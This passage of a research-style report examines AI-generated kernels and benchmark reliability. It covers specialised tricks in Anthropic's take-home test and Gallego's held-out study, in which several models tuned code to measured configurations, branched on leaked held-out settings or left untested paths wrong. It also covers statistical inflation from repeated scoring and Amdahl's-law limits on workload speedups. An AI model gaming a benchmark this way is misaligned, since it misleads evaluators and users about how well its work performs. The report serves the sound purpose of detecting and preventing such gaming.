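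One kernel that the team did count as a cheat is harder to classify. The reference scales each of 32 vectors to length 1, joins them into one long vector and scales that to length 1. Since the joined vector has length $\sqrt{32}$ before the final scaling, Gemini 3 Flash's kernel multiplied by $1/\sqrt{32}$ instead of measuring the length. This is correct unless one of the 32 original vectors is zero or nearly zero. A user who knew that their data never contained such vectors could use the kernel safely and get a speedup of 1.1.

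### What the tricks in Anthropic's test assume

According to Mintlify's documentation, which quotes the code, the official tests for Anthropic's accelerator challenge check correctness eight times with random numbers, always at one standard size (a fixed tree height, number of rounds and number of inputs). The development file contains a test for other sizes, but it is commented out. Paradigm also judges leaderboard entries only at the standard size.

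Mintlify shows that the submitted Python program receives the sizes as arguments, so the program can handle different sizes even if each kernel it generates works at only one.

| Trick | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Shorten the hash by algebra | The hash's given operations and constants |
| Write memory addresses into the code | Arrays of known size in a known order |
| Unroll all the rounds | A known number of rounds and inputs |
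| Reorder loads and stores freely | The tree and the results occupy separate memory |
| Use selection trees, and drop the wrap-around check | A known tree height, and every input starting at the root |
| Leave out the final positions | An evaluator that does not require them |

The hash shortcuts assume the least. trirpi's *anthropic performance takehome* lists the six stages and their constants, which are part of the task's definition, so a kernel that uses the shortcuts is still correct for every input. If Anthropic changed a constant in one of the multiply-add stages, the Python program could recompute the shortcut. If Anthropic replaced an addition with an XOR, the shortcut might no longer work. Leaving out the last constant also involves swapping left and right, and if that constant were even, the swap would send every affected input the wrong way.

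The memory optimisations rely on the benchmark's fixed memory layout. The starting code reads the addresses of its arrays from a header in memory. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* describes a 1,158-cycle kernel that skips the header, because the tree always begins at address 7 and the other arrays follow directly. Its scheduler also ignores the usual rule that a load must not move past a store that might write to the same address. This is safe because the kernel reads nodes from one region and writes results to another.

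Whether a kernel needs the wrap-around check depends on where the inputs start. After every move, the reference code checks whether an input has gone past the last node and, if so, returns it to the root. The 1,158-cycle kernel counts rounds instead. Every input that starts at the root of this tree leaves the bottom after exactly 11 moves, so the kernel can reset all the positions then without checking them. Keeping the check would take at least a comparison and a multiplication by 0 or 1 per step. That is 8,192 operations in total, or about 137 cycles at 60 operations per cycle.

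Starting at the root is worth much more than that, because selection trees work only if each input's level is known. If inputs could start anywhere, a kernel would probably have to fetch nearly every node from memory, and it could not get far below the load bound of 2,048 cycles. The scores from 1,790 down to 999 almost certainly depend on every input starting at the root. The reference code reads the starting positions from memory and would accept any values, but the test always puts every input at the root.

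Skipping the stores of the final positions relies on the evaluator not checking them, rather than on the inputs. The 1,158-cycle kernel stores them anyway, using 32 of its 64 final vector stores, or 16 cycles' worth of store slots.

All these tricks are legitimate for a claim such as "999 cycles on Anthropic's test", but a broader claim about traversing trees that relied on them would be misleading unless it stated the conditions.

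### One kernel rerun at smaller sizes

*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* runs the same Python program at six smaller sizes to show that it was not overfitted, and reports even larger speedups there. Those speedups are wrong because the test script divides 147,734 cycles, which Mintlify notes is the starting code's count at the standard size, by the program's count at the smaller size.

The starting code takes about 36 cycles per step, so its time at other sizes is easy to estimate. The last column uses this estimate.

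| Tree height | Rounds | Inputs | Cycles | Printed speedup | Estimated true speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 128 | 156 | 947 | 118 |
| 3 | 5 | 128 | 233 | 634 | 99 |
| 4 | 6 | 128 | 251 | 589 | 110 |
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 284 | 520 | 130 |
| 3 | 5 | 256 | 419 | 353 | 110 |
| 4 | 6 | 256 | 462 | 320 | 120 |
| 10 | 16 | 256 | 1,218 | 121 | 121 |

The speedup is therefore about the same at every size. This is still good evidence that the program is not tied to one size, since the script also checks the output. The six sizes are easy, though. Trees of height 2 or 3 have no levels below the ones the selection trees cover, so the kernel never has to look up scattered nodes. The reruns include no taller tree, no batch larger than 256 and no input that starts below the root. The engineer describes the ordering that made the standard size fit in scratch memory as "a fairly lucky coincidence",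 so a larger batch might not fit.

### A shortcut that would not have worked in the real task

A solution can also be fully general for the benchmark's task but not work for the real problem behind it. When Hume tried to replace the hiring test, he simplified a real optimisation from his work at Anthropic. The task was to transpose data (swap its rows and columns) in a TPU's registers without bank conflicts, which are delays that occur when several accesses need the same part of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the conflicts by transposing the whole computation instead of the data. Hume had not thought of this and called it a great optimisation. It broke no rule of the simplified problem, but it would not have worked in his real case, which had a constraint that the simplified version lacked. He changed the problem to rule it out.

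### Gallego's held-out experiment

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tested how often specialised code gives misleading results when a benchmark requires general code. It used 22 tasks on an Apple M1 Pro chip. Ten were the scientific tasks of Metal-Sci, and 12 were new cryptographic tasks, called Metal-ZK, whose output must match the reference bit for bit. Each kernel receives its settings at run time, such as the problem size or a prime used in the arithmetic, and the task descriptions require it to handle them generally.

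Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on the tasks in a simple search that keeps the better of two kernels:

1. The model reads the task description, the best kernel so far, and its previous attempt with the results.
2. It writes one new kernel.
3. The evaluator runs the kernel at three configurations and reports its speed and correctness at each.
4. The new kernel replaces the best one if it is correct at all three and has a higher geometric mean speed.
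5. After the last round, usually between the tenth and the fifteenth, the evaluator runs the surviving kernel at a held-out configuration, for which the model has received no feedback.

Nobody told the models to exploit the benchmark. Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced what Gallego counts as a win, a kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel across the three configurations. In 16 of the 53 (30%), the kernel did not reach this speedup at the held-out configuration. Ten were slower there than the starting kernel, four were about as fast, and two gave wrong output.

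Gallego sorts the causes into four modes, plus a benign group. In the table, both speedups are relative to the starting kernel.

| What happened | Wins affected | Example | Speedup at the three configurations | Speedup at the held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model tuned the measured case and neglected the rest | 9 failed | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Code that never ran during the search was wrong | 2 failed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, lookup argument | 36.5 | Wrong output |
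| The kernel had a branch for a held-out setting that the task description revealed | 4 passed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Keccak hash | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| The method suited the statistics of the test data or sizes | 3 failed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket sums | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Benign: the held-out case had no room for improvement | 2 failed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, number transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |

**Neglected cases.** Sumcheck is a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies the entries of $d$ tables and adds up the products. The three configurations that were not held out all had $d=2$. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a fast path for $d=2$, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left slower general code for everything else. The held-out configuration had $d=3$ and a different prime, so it used the general code. GPT-5.5's kernel kept much more of its gain, though its speedup fell from 10.1 to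 4.28 on the held-out configuration, so a faster general kernel was possible.

A fast path for a common case is often good engineering, and this kernel was correct at $d=3$. The figure of 8.14 is misleading only if it is read as a speedup for sumcheck in general. The model could probably have avoided the drop below 1 by keeping the starting kernel's code for the other cases.

The same problem can occur without a branch. Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine so that each thread kept a table of 16 values. At the measured settings, the kernel uses the routine three times per thread, and the rewrite made the kernel 2.10 times as fast. At the held-out setting, the kernel uses the routine 15 times per thread. The tables no longer fitted in the registers, and the new version ran only 0.34 times as fast as the old one. The held-out setting never appeared in the model's reasoning over ten rounds.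 This looks more like neglect than an attempt to exploit the benchmark.

In the lookup task, a kernel has to work with either of two primes, but all three configurations used the same one. In Gemini's code for the other prime, a constant that should have been 9,162,596,893 was off by 5. The search never ran that code, so it could not detect the mistake. GPT-5.5 used the right constant, and its speedups were 46.0 and 27.2.

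Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake in a statistical sampling task from Gallego's earlier work. Its kernel had separate versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent every other case to the 32-dimension version, so it gave wrong results at the held-out dimension of 24. Both kernels are specialised, but they are also incorrect and still passed their tests.

Three of the 12 cryptographic task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake. The description for the Keccak hash said that the held-out case would use SHAKE128, a variant of the hash, and Gemini wrote a branch labelled "SHAKE128 Fast Path". The kernel passed the held-out check with a 15.7x speedup, but this showed only that it was fast at a setting disclosed in the task description.

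Writing separate code for each known setting can be legitimate. On another hash task, Opus 4.7 wrote versions for all three announced widths and tuned them equally. Gallego counts the resulting held-out speedup of 1.06 as genuine.

Some kernels relied on how the data used in the search was distributed. The bucket task sorts points into buckets and adds up each bucket. The search used evenly spread data, so each bucket received only a few points. Gemini's kernel gave each bucket to one thread, which added its points one at a time. In the held-out data, about 38% of the points fell into one bucket, so a single thread had to do much of the work while others waited. Opus 4.7's kernel also relied on an even spread, using a list sized for such data and a slow fallback when the list overflowed. Its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18 on the held-out data, which still counted as a successful transfer.

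Two of the failures were benign. Gemini's number transform was faster than the starting kernel at small sizes, where arithmetic was the bottleneck, but memory bandwidth limited both kernels at the larger held-out size. In the other case, both kernels already ran at 97% of the hardware limit. No kernel could have been much faster there, so the failures are not evidence of specialisation.

Most gains survived a change of settings. Opus 4.7's kernel for adding points on an elliptic curve had a speedup of 2.70 at the three configurations and 2.71 on a different curve. It read the prime and a related constant from memory and used them throughout, so nothing in the code depended on the first curve.

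### Hiding the held-out setting

To test the effect of the leaks, Gallego reran the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with the held-out settings removed. With the original descriptions, four of the nine final kernels contained a branch for the held-out setting. With the settings removed, none of those four did.

However, GPT-5.5 added one new branch after guessing that a kernel tested on 16-byte hashes might also need to handle 32 bytes, the standard size in a published signature scheme. It tuned the code for every size the kernel supported, and the held-out speedup was 20.8. Hiding a setting therefore gives little protection if a model can guess it from public standards.

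Hiding the settings did not lower the pass rate, which was seven out of nine with the leak and eight out of nine without it. Gallego argues that the leak mattered mainly on the Kyber task, a step in an encryption method, because its held-out prime changes the arithmetic. The evidence for this is weak, since the three models' results changed in different directions.

| Model | Held-out speedup on Kyber with the leak | Without the leak |
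|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Gallego attributes GPT-5.5's decline to the missing information. But the other two models improved by at least as much, and knowing less about the test should not have helped them. With one run per cell, chance could explain all three changes. The disappearance of the branches is better evidence, even with so few kernels, because the prime numbers involved appeared in kernels only when the description named them.

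Zhang and colleagues also removed the test inputs and sizes from the prompt and had the models rewrite the four kernels they considered cheats. None of the earlier tricks still worked. Withholding the sizes conflicts with their own argument that writing an efficient kernel requires knowing them, so this approach suits benchmarks that require general code better than it suits KernelBench.

### How much weight the 30% figure can bear

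The 30% figure includes two benign cases. Without them, 14 of the 53 wins (26%) failed because of specialisation. Adding the four kernels that passed because of a leak brings the number of affected wins to 18 (34%). These figures depend on the chosen tasks and held-out settings, so they do not estimate how often AI-written kernels are over-specialised in general.

The sample is also small. If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. The uncertainty is probably greater, because three models worked on the same tasks and so the wins are not fully independent. One author designed the study and ran it on one chip, with one run per model and task and one held-out configuration per task.

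Some of the smaller slowdowns may be noise. On a heat simulation in Metal-Sci, GPT-5.5's final kernel ran at the same speed as the starting kernel at the three configurations, but its speedup was 0.82 at the held-out size. Opus 4.7's was 0.86. If timing noise caused those results, the failures in the same suite with held-out speedups of 0.88 to 1.01 are also uncertain. The drop to 0.23 for GPT-5.5's Fourier transform is too large to be timing noise. The cryptographic results are more reliable, since repeated measurements on three tasks limited by arithmetic varied by less than 1%.

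Gallego reran three of Opus 4.7's cryptographic tasks to see whether the failures would recur. The sumcheck kernel again lost its gain, with its speedup falling from 5.3 to 0.89 on held-out settings. This time the model had sped up the arithmetic for only one of the two primes, rather than writing a branch for $d=2$ as it had before. The multiplication task, where the held-out speedup had been 0.34, produced no faster kernel. The third task transferred well both times. Gallego concludes that the gap comes from the task and the search rather than from chance, but only one of the two failures recurred.

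Sorting the kernels into modes also required judgement. Claude Fable 5 graded them, and the author reviewed the grades. A second language model that did not know the first grades agreed on the mode in 15 of 21 cases, and on whether the kernel exploited the benchmark or failed for a benign reason in 18. Most disagreements concerned the boundary between two modes. The second model classified two of the three failures attributed to a fitted method as noise.

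The experiment is much stronger as evidence that these failures happen, because the faults are visible in the published code. An ordinary search that rewards speed at three settings can produce, without anyone asking for it, a kernel that is much slower or wrong at a fourth.

### Choosing held-out configurations

Gallego draws six rules for benchmark designers from these cases. Several concern the held-out setting, which should not appear in the task description or come from a short list that a model can guess. Only a few primes are common in this kind of cryptography, so a kernel can have a branch for each. Designers have more sizes to choose from. Two of GPT-5.5's kernels had special code for grid widths such as 256 and 1,024, and were exposed by the held-out widths of 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two.

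If the evaluator drew a size at random from 100,000 possibilities, a kernel with branches for three sizes would have a 0.003% chance of being tested on one of them. Gallego also proves a version of this argument. The argument does not cover kernels that have a branch for a whole range of sizes or rely on how the data is distributed, so a benchmark also needs held-out data of a different kind, as in the bucket task.

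Telling the model not to specialise its code is a weak defence. The sumcheck description forbade writing the settings into the code as constants. Opus 4.7's kernel read $d$ from memory, which met this rule, but then checked whether $d$ was 2.

The available checks catch different failures:

| Check | Neglected cases | Wrong code that never ran | Leaked settings | Methods fitted to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
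| Search the code for branches on particular settings | If there is an explicit branch | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Check the output at a held-out setting | No | Yes | No | No |
| Measure the speed at a held-out setting | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes, if the data or sizes differ enough |

Checking only the output would have missed all nine neglected cases, since those kernels were correct at the held-out setting. Eight of them were slower than the starting kernel. Searching the code takes little effort and catches explicit branches before any held-out run, but a person still has to decide whether a branch is a problem, because Opus 4.7's well-tuned hash kernel also had a branch for each width.

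Gallego also recommends reporting the cause of each failure along with the overall rate. The cause is easier to identify when each held-out configuration changes only one thing. The sumcheck configuration changed both the number of tables and the prime, so its result alone could not show which one the kernel depended on. After the rerun, Gallego tested the new kernel on each prime separately. With the prime used in the search, it was 3.7 to 11 times as fast as the starting kernel, but with the other it was only 0.85 to 1.17 times as fast.

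## Why repeated scoring inflates the best result

*AutoKernel* (2026) estimates that a kernel agent can score 300 to 400 versions of its code in ten hours. The best score from such a search tends to be too high for two reasons. Timing measurements are noisy, so the top kernel wins partly by luck. The search also gradually fits the code to the particular cases in the test, which inflates the score even if every measurement is exact.

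### Choosing the luckiest timing

Suppose an agent writes $K$ kernels that are all equally fast, and the evaluator times each with a random error whose standard deviation is $e$. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best kernel looks faster than it is by an average of $e\,\kappa_K$. Here $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 kernels and an error of 2%, this is

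$$2\%\times2.51\approx5\%.$$

| Kernels timed | $\kappa_K$ | Apparent gain with 2% noise | Apparent gain with 0.64% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 5.9% | 1.9% |

The last column uses the noise level that Chun measured with the improved grader for the RNGD chip. On GPUs, noise varies widely between kernels. In *KernelBrain* (2026), the slowest tenth of launches took at least 0.2% longer than the median for one kernel and at least 7.7% longer for another. Averaging many launches reduces this noise. Assuming normally distributed noise probably also exaggerates the bias, because interference can slow a kernel by much more than chance can speed it up.

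Kernels in a real search are not equally fast. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case for language models that rewrite their own instructions. If the candidates' true speeds have standard deviation $s$, the winner's score is too high by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K.$$

| Spread of true speeds, $s$ | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real lead | Overstatement |
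|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 25.6% | 24.6% | 1.0% |

These figures, which are for 100 kernels and 2% noise, show that noise matters most when the candidates are nearly tied. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the same for randomised experiments. Candidates are often nearly tied late in a kernel search, when each change gains a percent or two.

Noise cannot explain large gains from later attempts. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du et al., 2026), a benchmark for Arm processors, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's best result was 23% to 25% higher after 100 tool calls than after 40. If the noise were 2%, luck in the extra attempts would add only about 0.7%. The paper attributes most of the gain to structural rewrites of a few kernels.

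### How a lucky score affects the rest of the search

Many agents keep any change that scores better than the current best kernel. Suppose a change makes the kernel 2% slower and the comparison has 2% noise. The agent will accept it about 16% of the time, and when it does, the slower kernel will look about 1% faster on average.

When a search accepts a candidate because of a lucky score, it then compares later candidates with a score that is too high. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes this in a search that improves the software around a language model, where one lucky score led the system to reject the next eight candidates. To address this, the team measured each newly accepted version again before judging the next candidate.

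*Warpline* (2026), a kernel-optimisation system, times the old and new kernels in the order old, new, new, old, which cancels the effect of a steady drift in the machine's speed. It accepts a correct new kernel only if the relative improvement exceeds half the range of the old kernel's timings divided by their median. A margin like this prevents many false improvements, but the accepted timings can still be too favourable, because a lucky timing helps a kernel clear the margin.

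### Simulators and fresh timings

A deterministic simulator has $e=0$, so the overstatement is zero no matter how many kernels the agent tries. If the best kernel from 596 attempts on Anthropic's test takes 1,103 cycles, it will take 1,103 cycles every time. But luck still affects which kernels an agent finds, so the best of several runs can overstate what the agent usually achieves.

On real hardware, timing the winner again removes the bias because the error in the new timing did not affect the choice. In the example of 100 equal kernels, the winner's apparent 5% lead would disappear on average. The tester must report the new timing alone, since averaging it with the old one would keep half the bias. Re-timing ten equally fast finalists and choosing the best would again overstate the result, by about 3%. Poddar and colleagues list independent timing of their search's winners as future work.

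Retiming kernels does not correct an error that affects every run in the same way. Qu and colleagues measured a mean speedup of 5.30 on their own faster-clocked GPUs, compared with 4.47 based mostly on official timings. Retiming the kernels on those GPUs would give about 5.30 again.

### What exact scores reveal about the test

Adaptation has a different cause. A test contains only some of the cases a user might meet, and each "better" or "worse" result reveals something about which ones. Machine-learning researchers studied this problem in holdout sets, the data they set aside to check a model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a holdout set gives a fair estimate only if the model does not depend on it. Revising a model after seeing its holdout score breaks that condition.

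Gallego applies the idea to kernel searches, with these definitions:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of test instances, each a configuration with its input data |
| $\hat J(c)$ | Average score of kernel $c$ on those $N$ instances |
| $J(c)$ | Expected score of $c$ on a new instance from the same source |
| $B$ | Difference between the highest and lowest possible score on one instance |
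| $k$ | Total feedback the search receives, in bits |
| $\beta$ | Accepted probability that the guarantee fails |

The first theorem limits how far a score can exceed its true value. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every kernel the search tries satisfies

$$\hat J(c)-J(c)\le r,\qquad r=B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

Ignoring constants, $r$ is of order $B\sqrt{(k+\ln(1/\beta))/N}$. The proof has three steps:

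1. For one kernel chosen before the test instances are drawn, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of an overstatement above $r$ at no more than $e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$.
2. The search's next kernel depends only on the feedback so far and its own random choices. With $k$ bits of feedback, it can reach at most $2^{k+1}$ different kernels, and anyone who knew those random choices could list them all in advance.
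3. The chance that any kernel on the list exceeds the limit is at most $2^{k+1}e^{-2Nr^2/B^2}$. Setting this equal to $\beta$ gives the formula for $r$.

Dwork and colleagues use the same counting argument for data analysis. It holds for any search, whatever the agent intends.

The next table gives $r$ as a share of the score range $B$, with $\beta=0.05$. Ten rounds of "better or worse" feedback amount to ten bits. Gallego's searches returned three speeds per round. He counts each speed as 64 bits, which makes 1,920 bits over ten rounds.

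| Test instances | 10 bits | 100 bits | 1,920 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 133% | 349% | 1,491% |
| 530 | 10% | 26% | 112% |
| 5,000 | 3.3% | 8.5% | 37% |
| 67,000 | 0.9% | 2.3% | 10% |

A limit above 100% guarantees nothing, since no score can be wrong by more than its whole range. With three configurations, the limit is above 100% after only ten one-bit answers. With 5,000 instances, the same ten answers inflate the score by at most 3.3% of its range, with 95% probability. The limits in the 1,920-bit column are pessimistic because many digits of a measured speed are noise and reveal little about the test.

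### A search that learns only the test

The second theorem shows that inflation can actually grow at this rate. It assumes that a kernel can recognise which of $m$ equally likely groups an instance belongs to, for example by reading the matrix size. It also assumes that the programmer can make the kernel score $\sigma$ above a normal level on any chosen groups and $\sigma$ below it on others. The search then works as follows:

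1. It arranges the groups in pairs.
2. For each pair, it submits a kernel that is fast on one group and slow on the other, and asks whether this kernel scores at least as well as a plain one. The answer reveals which group has more instances in the test.
3. It builds a final kernel that is fast on the more common group in each pair and slow on the other.

Suppose the test has 48 instances in 12 groups, and one pair of groups happens to have six instances in one and two in the other. Making the kernel faster on the group of six and slower on the group of two by the same amount improves the test score. The kernel's true average does not change, because new instances are equally likely to fall in either group.

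If $m$ is even and no more than $N/4$, the expected inflation of the final kernel $\hat c$ is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat J(\hat c)-J(\hat c)]\ge\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}.$$

The search uses $k=m/2$ one-bit answers, so the inflation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/N}$, as in the upper limit. For 48 instances and 12 groups, with $\sigma=B/2$, six answers guarantee an average inflation of at least 3% of the score range. In Gallego's simulation, the average was about 14%. Scaling that result to 5,000 instances with the same 12 groups gives about 1.4%. Reaching 14% at that size would take 1,250 groups and 625 answers.

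### How well the model fits kernel benchmarks

Gallego took two standard inequalities as given and had the rest of the proofs checked by computer. It is still uncertain how well the proofs' assumptions match a real benchmark.

Both theorems assume that the test instances are independent random draws from the cases that matter to the user, but designers of kernel benchmarks usually choose a short list of sizes by hand. The second theorem also needs at least eight instances, so it does not cover Gallego's suites, which have three configurations per task. He argues that a fixed list makes recognition even easier, which is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it.

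It is realistic to assume that kernels can recognise an instance, since most can read its sizes. The exact trade between fast and slow groups is less realistic. An engineer who adds a fast path for one size rarely slows down another by the same amount, so the kernel's true average performance often improves too. A specialised kernel may therefore be a real improvement that the score exaggerates, whereas the final kernel in the proof gains nothing on new instances.

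The search in the proof also uses carefully designed queries and compares each kernel with a fixed reference, whereas an ordinary agent tries to write fast code and compares each kernel with the current best. The theorem proves only that some search can produce the inflation, not that it is "inevitable", as Gallego calls it.

He also proves a limit on the expected inflation for kernels that recognise only individually named settings. If a kernel contains at most $L$ named settings and no setting has a probability above $\mu$, the expected inflation is at most $2\sigma L\sqrt{\mu/N}$. With 2,048 instances, 128 named settings and about 100,000 possible sizes, the limit is $0.018\sigma$, whereas the simulated inflation is about $0.14\sigma$ when the settings come from a short list.

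### Giving the search less information

An evaluator can reduce inflation by revealing less, because inflation depends on the amount of feedback. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training data with its score on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and it stops returning scores after a set number of such cases. A kernel benchmark could similarly confirm that a gain at the practice sizes holds at hidden sizes, without revealing the hidden times.

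Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, an entrant can see only about 100 improvements, however many entries they submit. For $T$ submissions and $N$ test examples, the error is at most of order

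$$\left(\frac{\ln(TN)}{N}\right)^{1/3}.$$

On an ordinary leaderboard, an attacker can cause an error of order $\sqrt{T/N}$ by submitting sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeping those that score better than chance, and taking a majority vote among them. The combined answers score well on the leaderboard's examples but no better than chance on others.

The Ladder uses its margin to control what the entrant learns. *Warpline* uses a similar margin to decide which kernels the search keeps, so an agent that sees the timing of every rejected kernel can still adapt to the test.

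### How much inflation occurs in practice

Large test sets have remained reliable under repeated use. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, where entrants see a public score but a private one decides the winner. It found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the top entries. The exceptions included a competition with 90 public test examples and one whose roughly 4,000 examples came from only seven people. Kernel benchmarks can have a similar lack of variety, since a thousand random inputs at one matrix size still test only that size.

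In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final score exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the search reused 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. This gap came from both selecting lucky results and adapting to the reused questions. It mattered most when little real improvement remained. When an existing prompt optimiser was restarted from its own best program with 16 questions, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

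Searches over code show mixed results. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) re-scored contest programs on private tests. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 despite a better public score. The comparison covered only 30 pairs of runs and problems.

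None of these studies measures kernel speed. Kernels may adapt less to their tests than prompts do, because a change that helps at one size often helps at similar sizes, but a kernel can contain a separate branch for each test size. Gallego's finding that 30% of gains failed at a held-out configuration is more direct evidence. However, it does not measure the inflation in his theorem, which concerns an average over all instances.

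New test cases correct for adaptation just as new timings correct for noise. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 unused questions, the average bias disappeared and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. A kernel developer could likewise time the starting and final kernels at several input sizes not used in the search. If the agent sees those times and continues working, the next check needs new sizes.

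## Whether faster kernels speed up whole workloads

A kernel accounts for only part of a program's running time, so a large speedup of the kernel can be a small one for the program. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967. Suppose a program takes time $T$ and spends a fraction $f$ of it in one kernel. If a new kernel is $S$ times as fast, that part shrinks from $fT$ to $fT/S$, while the rest still takes $(1-f)T$. Dividing the old time by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

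$$\text{program speedup}=\frac{T}{(1-f)T+fT/S}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/S}.$$

| Kernel's share of the time, $f$ | Kernel speedup, $S$ | Program speedup | Running time saved | Program speedup if the kernel took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.089 | 1.235 | 1.017 | 1.7% | 1.10 |
| 0.582 | 1.552 | 1.261 | 20.7% | 2.39 |

A 26% speedup and a 20.7% reduction in running time describe the same result. A program that took 100 seconds now takes 79.3, and 100/79.3 is 1.26.

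Amdahl's law assumes that the new kernel runs as fast inside the program as it did in its own test, and that installing it doesn't change the rest of the program. Either assumption may be wrong for code written by agents.

### How much of the running time agents can reach

Kernel benchmarks measure $S$ but not $f$. Agarwal and colleagues estimated both. They had GPT-5.6 write kernels for 56 of KernelBench's single-operation problems on A100 GPUs and compared each with the fastest of three baselines. After a faulty kernel scored a speedup of 283, they re-tested every claimed gain in a separate process. They verified speedups on 22 of the 56 problems, with a median of 1.235 and a maximum of 3.06.

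The team then profiled seven workloads and sorted their GPU kernels. It classed matrix multiplications, convolutions and FlashAttention from established libraries as already optimal. It classed normalisation, softmax, sums, table lookups and operations on single elements as addressable, meaning that an agent could plausibly improve them. Most of the remaining time was spent copying and rearranging data.

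| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable | Program speedup if the addressable part took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), inference | 85.9% | 8.9% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, training | 64.4% | 16.1% | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, inference | 79.8% | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| DLRM recommender, training | 32.5% | 41.9% | 1.72 |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, inference | 36.8% | 46.1% | 1.86 |
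| ResNet-50 image classifier, training | 29.0% | 55.3% | 2.24 |
| DLRM recommender, inference | 37.4% | 58.2% | 2.39 |

The first three workloads, all transformers, have the least addressable time. In the 70B model, four matrix multiplication kernels take 82.8% of the running time. Larger models have larger multiplications, so their addressable share is smaller.

To estimate a realistic gain, the team also allowed for kernels that fail to beat the baseline, since nobody would install those. If $w$ is the share of kernels that win, then

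$$\text{time saved}=f\,w\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right).$$

The paper estimates a gain of roughly 1% on transformers. With a KernelBench win rate of 37% and the median speedup of 1.235, the formula gives 0.6% for the 70B model and 1.2% for inference with the 14B model. The paper's table lists higher figures for transformers, 1.3% to 2.5%, but these use the win rate and speedup from recommender kernels.

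For recommenders, the team wrote 12 new problems in KernelBench's format. Generated kernels won on five of them (41.7%), with a median speedup of 1.552. The largest speedup, 6.9, came from a kernel that performs eight table lookups at once and writes the joined result directly. The projected saving for recommender inference is therefore

$$0.582\times0.417\times\left(1-\frac{1}{1.552}\right)\approx8.63\%.$$

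This is much lower than the 26% in the first table, mainly because the 26% assumes that every addressable kernel gets faster. The two figures also use different measures. A saving of 8.63% of the running time corresponds to a speedup of 9.4%.

The formula only roughly approximates the time saved here, because it treats the share of problems won as a share of running time. One lookup kernel takes 37.4% of the recommender's inference time. Speeding up that kernel alone by a factor of 1.552 would save 13.3% of the total inference time, while speeding up all the other addressable kernels by the same factor would save only 7.4%. These figures are projected from profiles taken at one batch size each, not measured by running a model with the new kernels installed.

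Some kernels in the "already optimal" group may no longer belong there. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to write kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as existing ones on a B200, with no special tools and no instructions on how to optimise. By the team's own timings, the kernels beat open-source libraries on 8 of 10 operations, with speedups from 1.14 times (for the backward pass of attention, used in training) to 2.34 times. On the forward pass of attention, Fable 5.1's kernels reached only 0.77 times the library's speed, but kernels from NVIDIA's agent system AVO reached 1.18 times.

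Even modest progress on matrix multiplication would speed up large transformers more than anything in the addressable group. If an agent sped up the "already optimal" 85.9% of the 70B model by just 5%, the model would run 4.3% faster, more than twice the gain in the first row of the Amdahl table.

### Kernels installed in complete models

In *FASTKERNELS*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agents' kernels inside 11 complete models, including language models, an image generator, an object detector and a protein-structure model. Five agents spent about 6,900 agent-hours on 132 operations from these models. The baselines were the kernels that production software such as vLLM already uses, which are much harder to beat than plain PyTorch.

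The evaluation had two stages:

1. The evaluator timed each kernel alone on a B200, at sizes recorded while the models ran real workloads. A kernel won if it was correct on every tested case and at least as fast as the production kernel on average.
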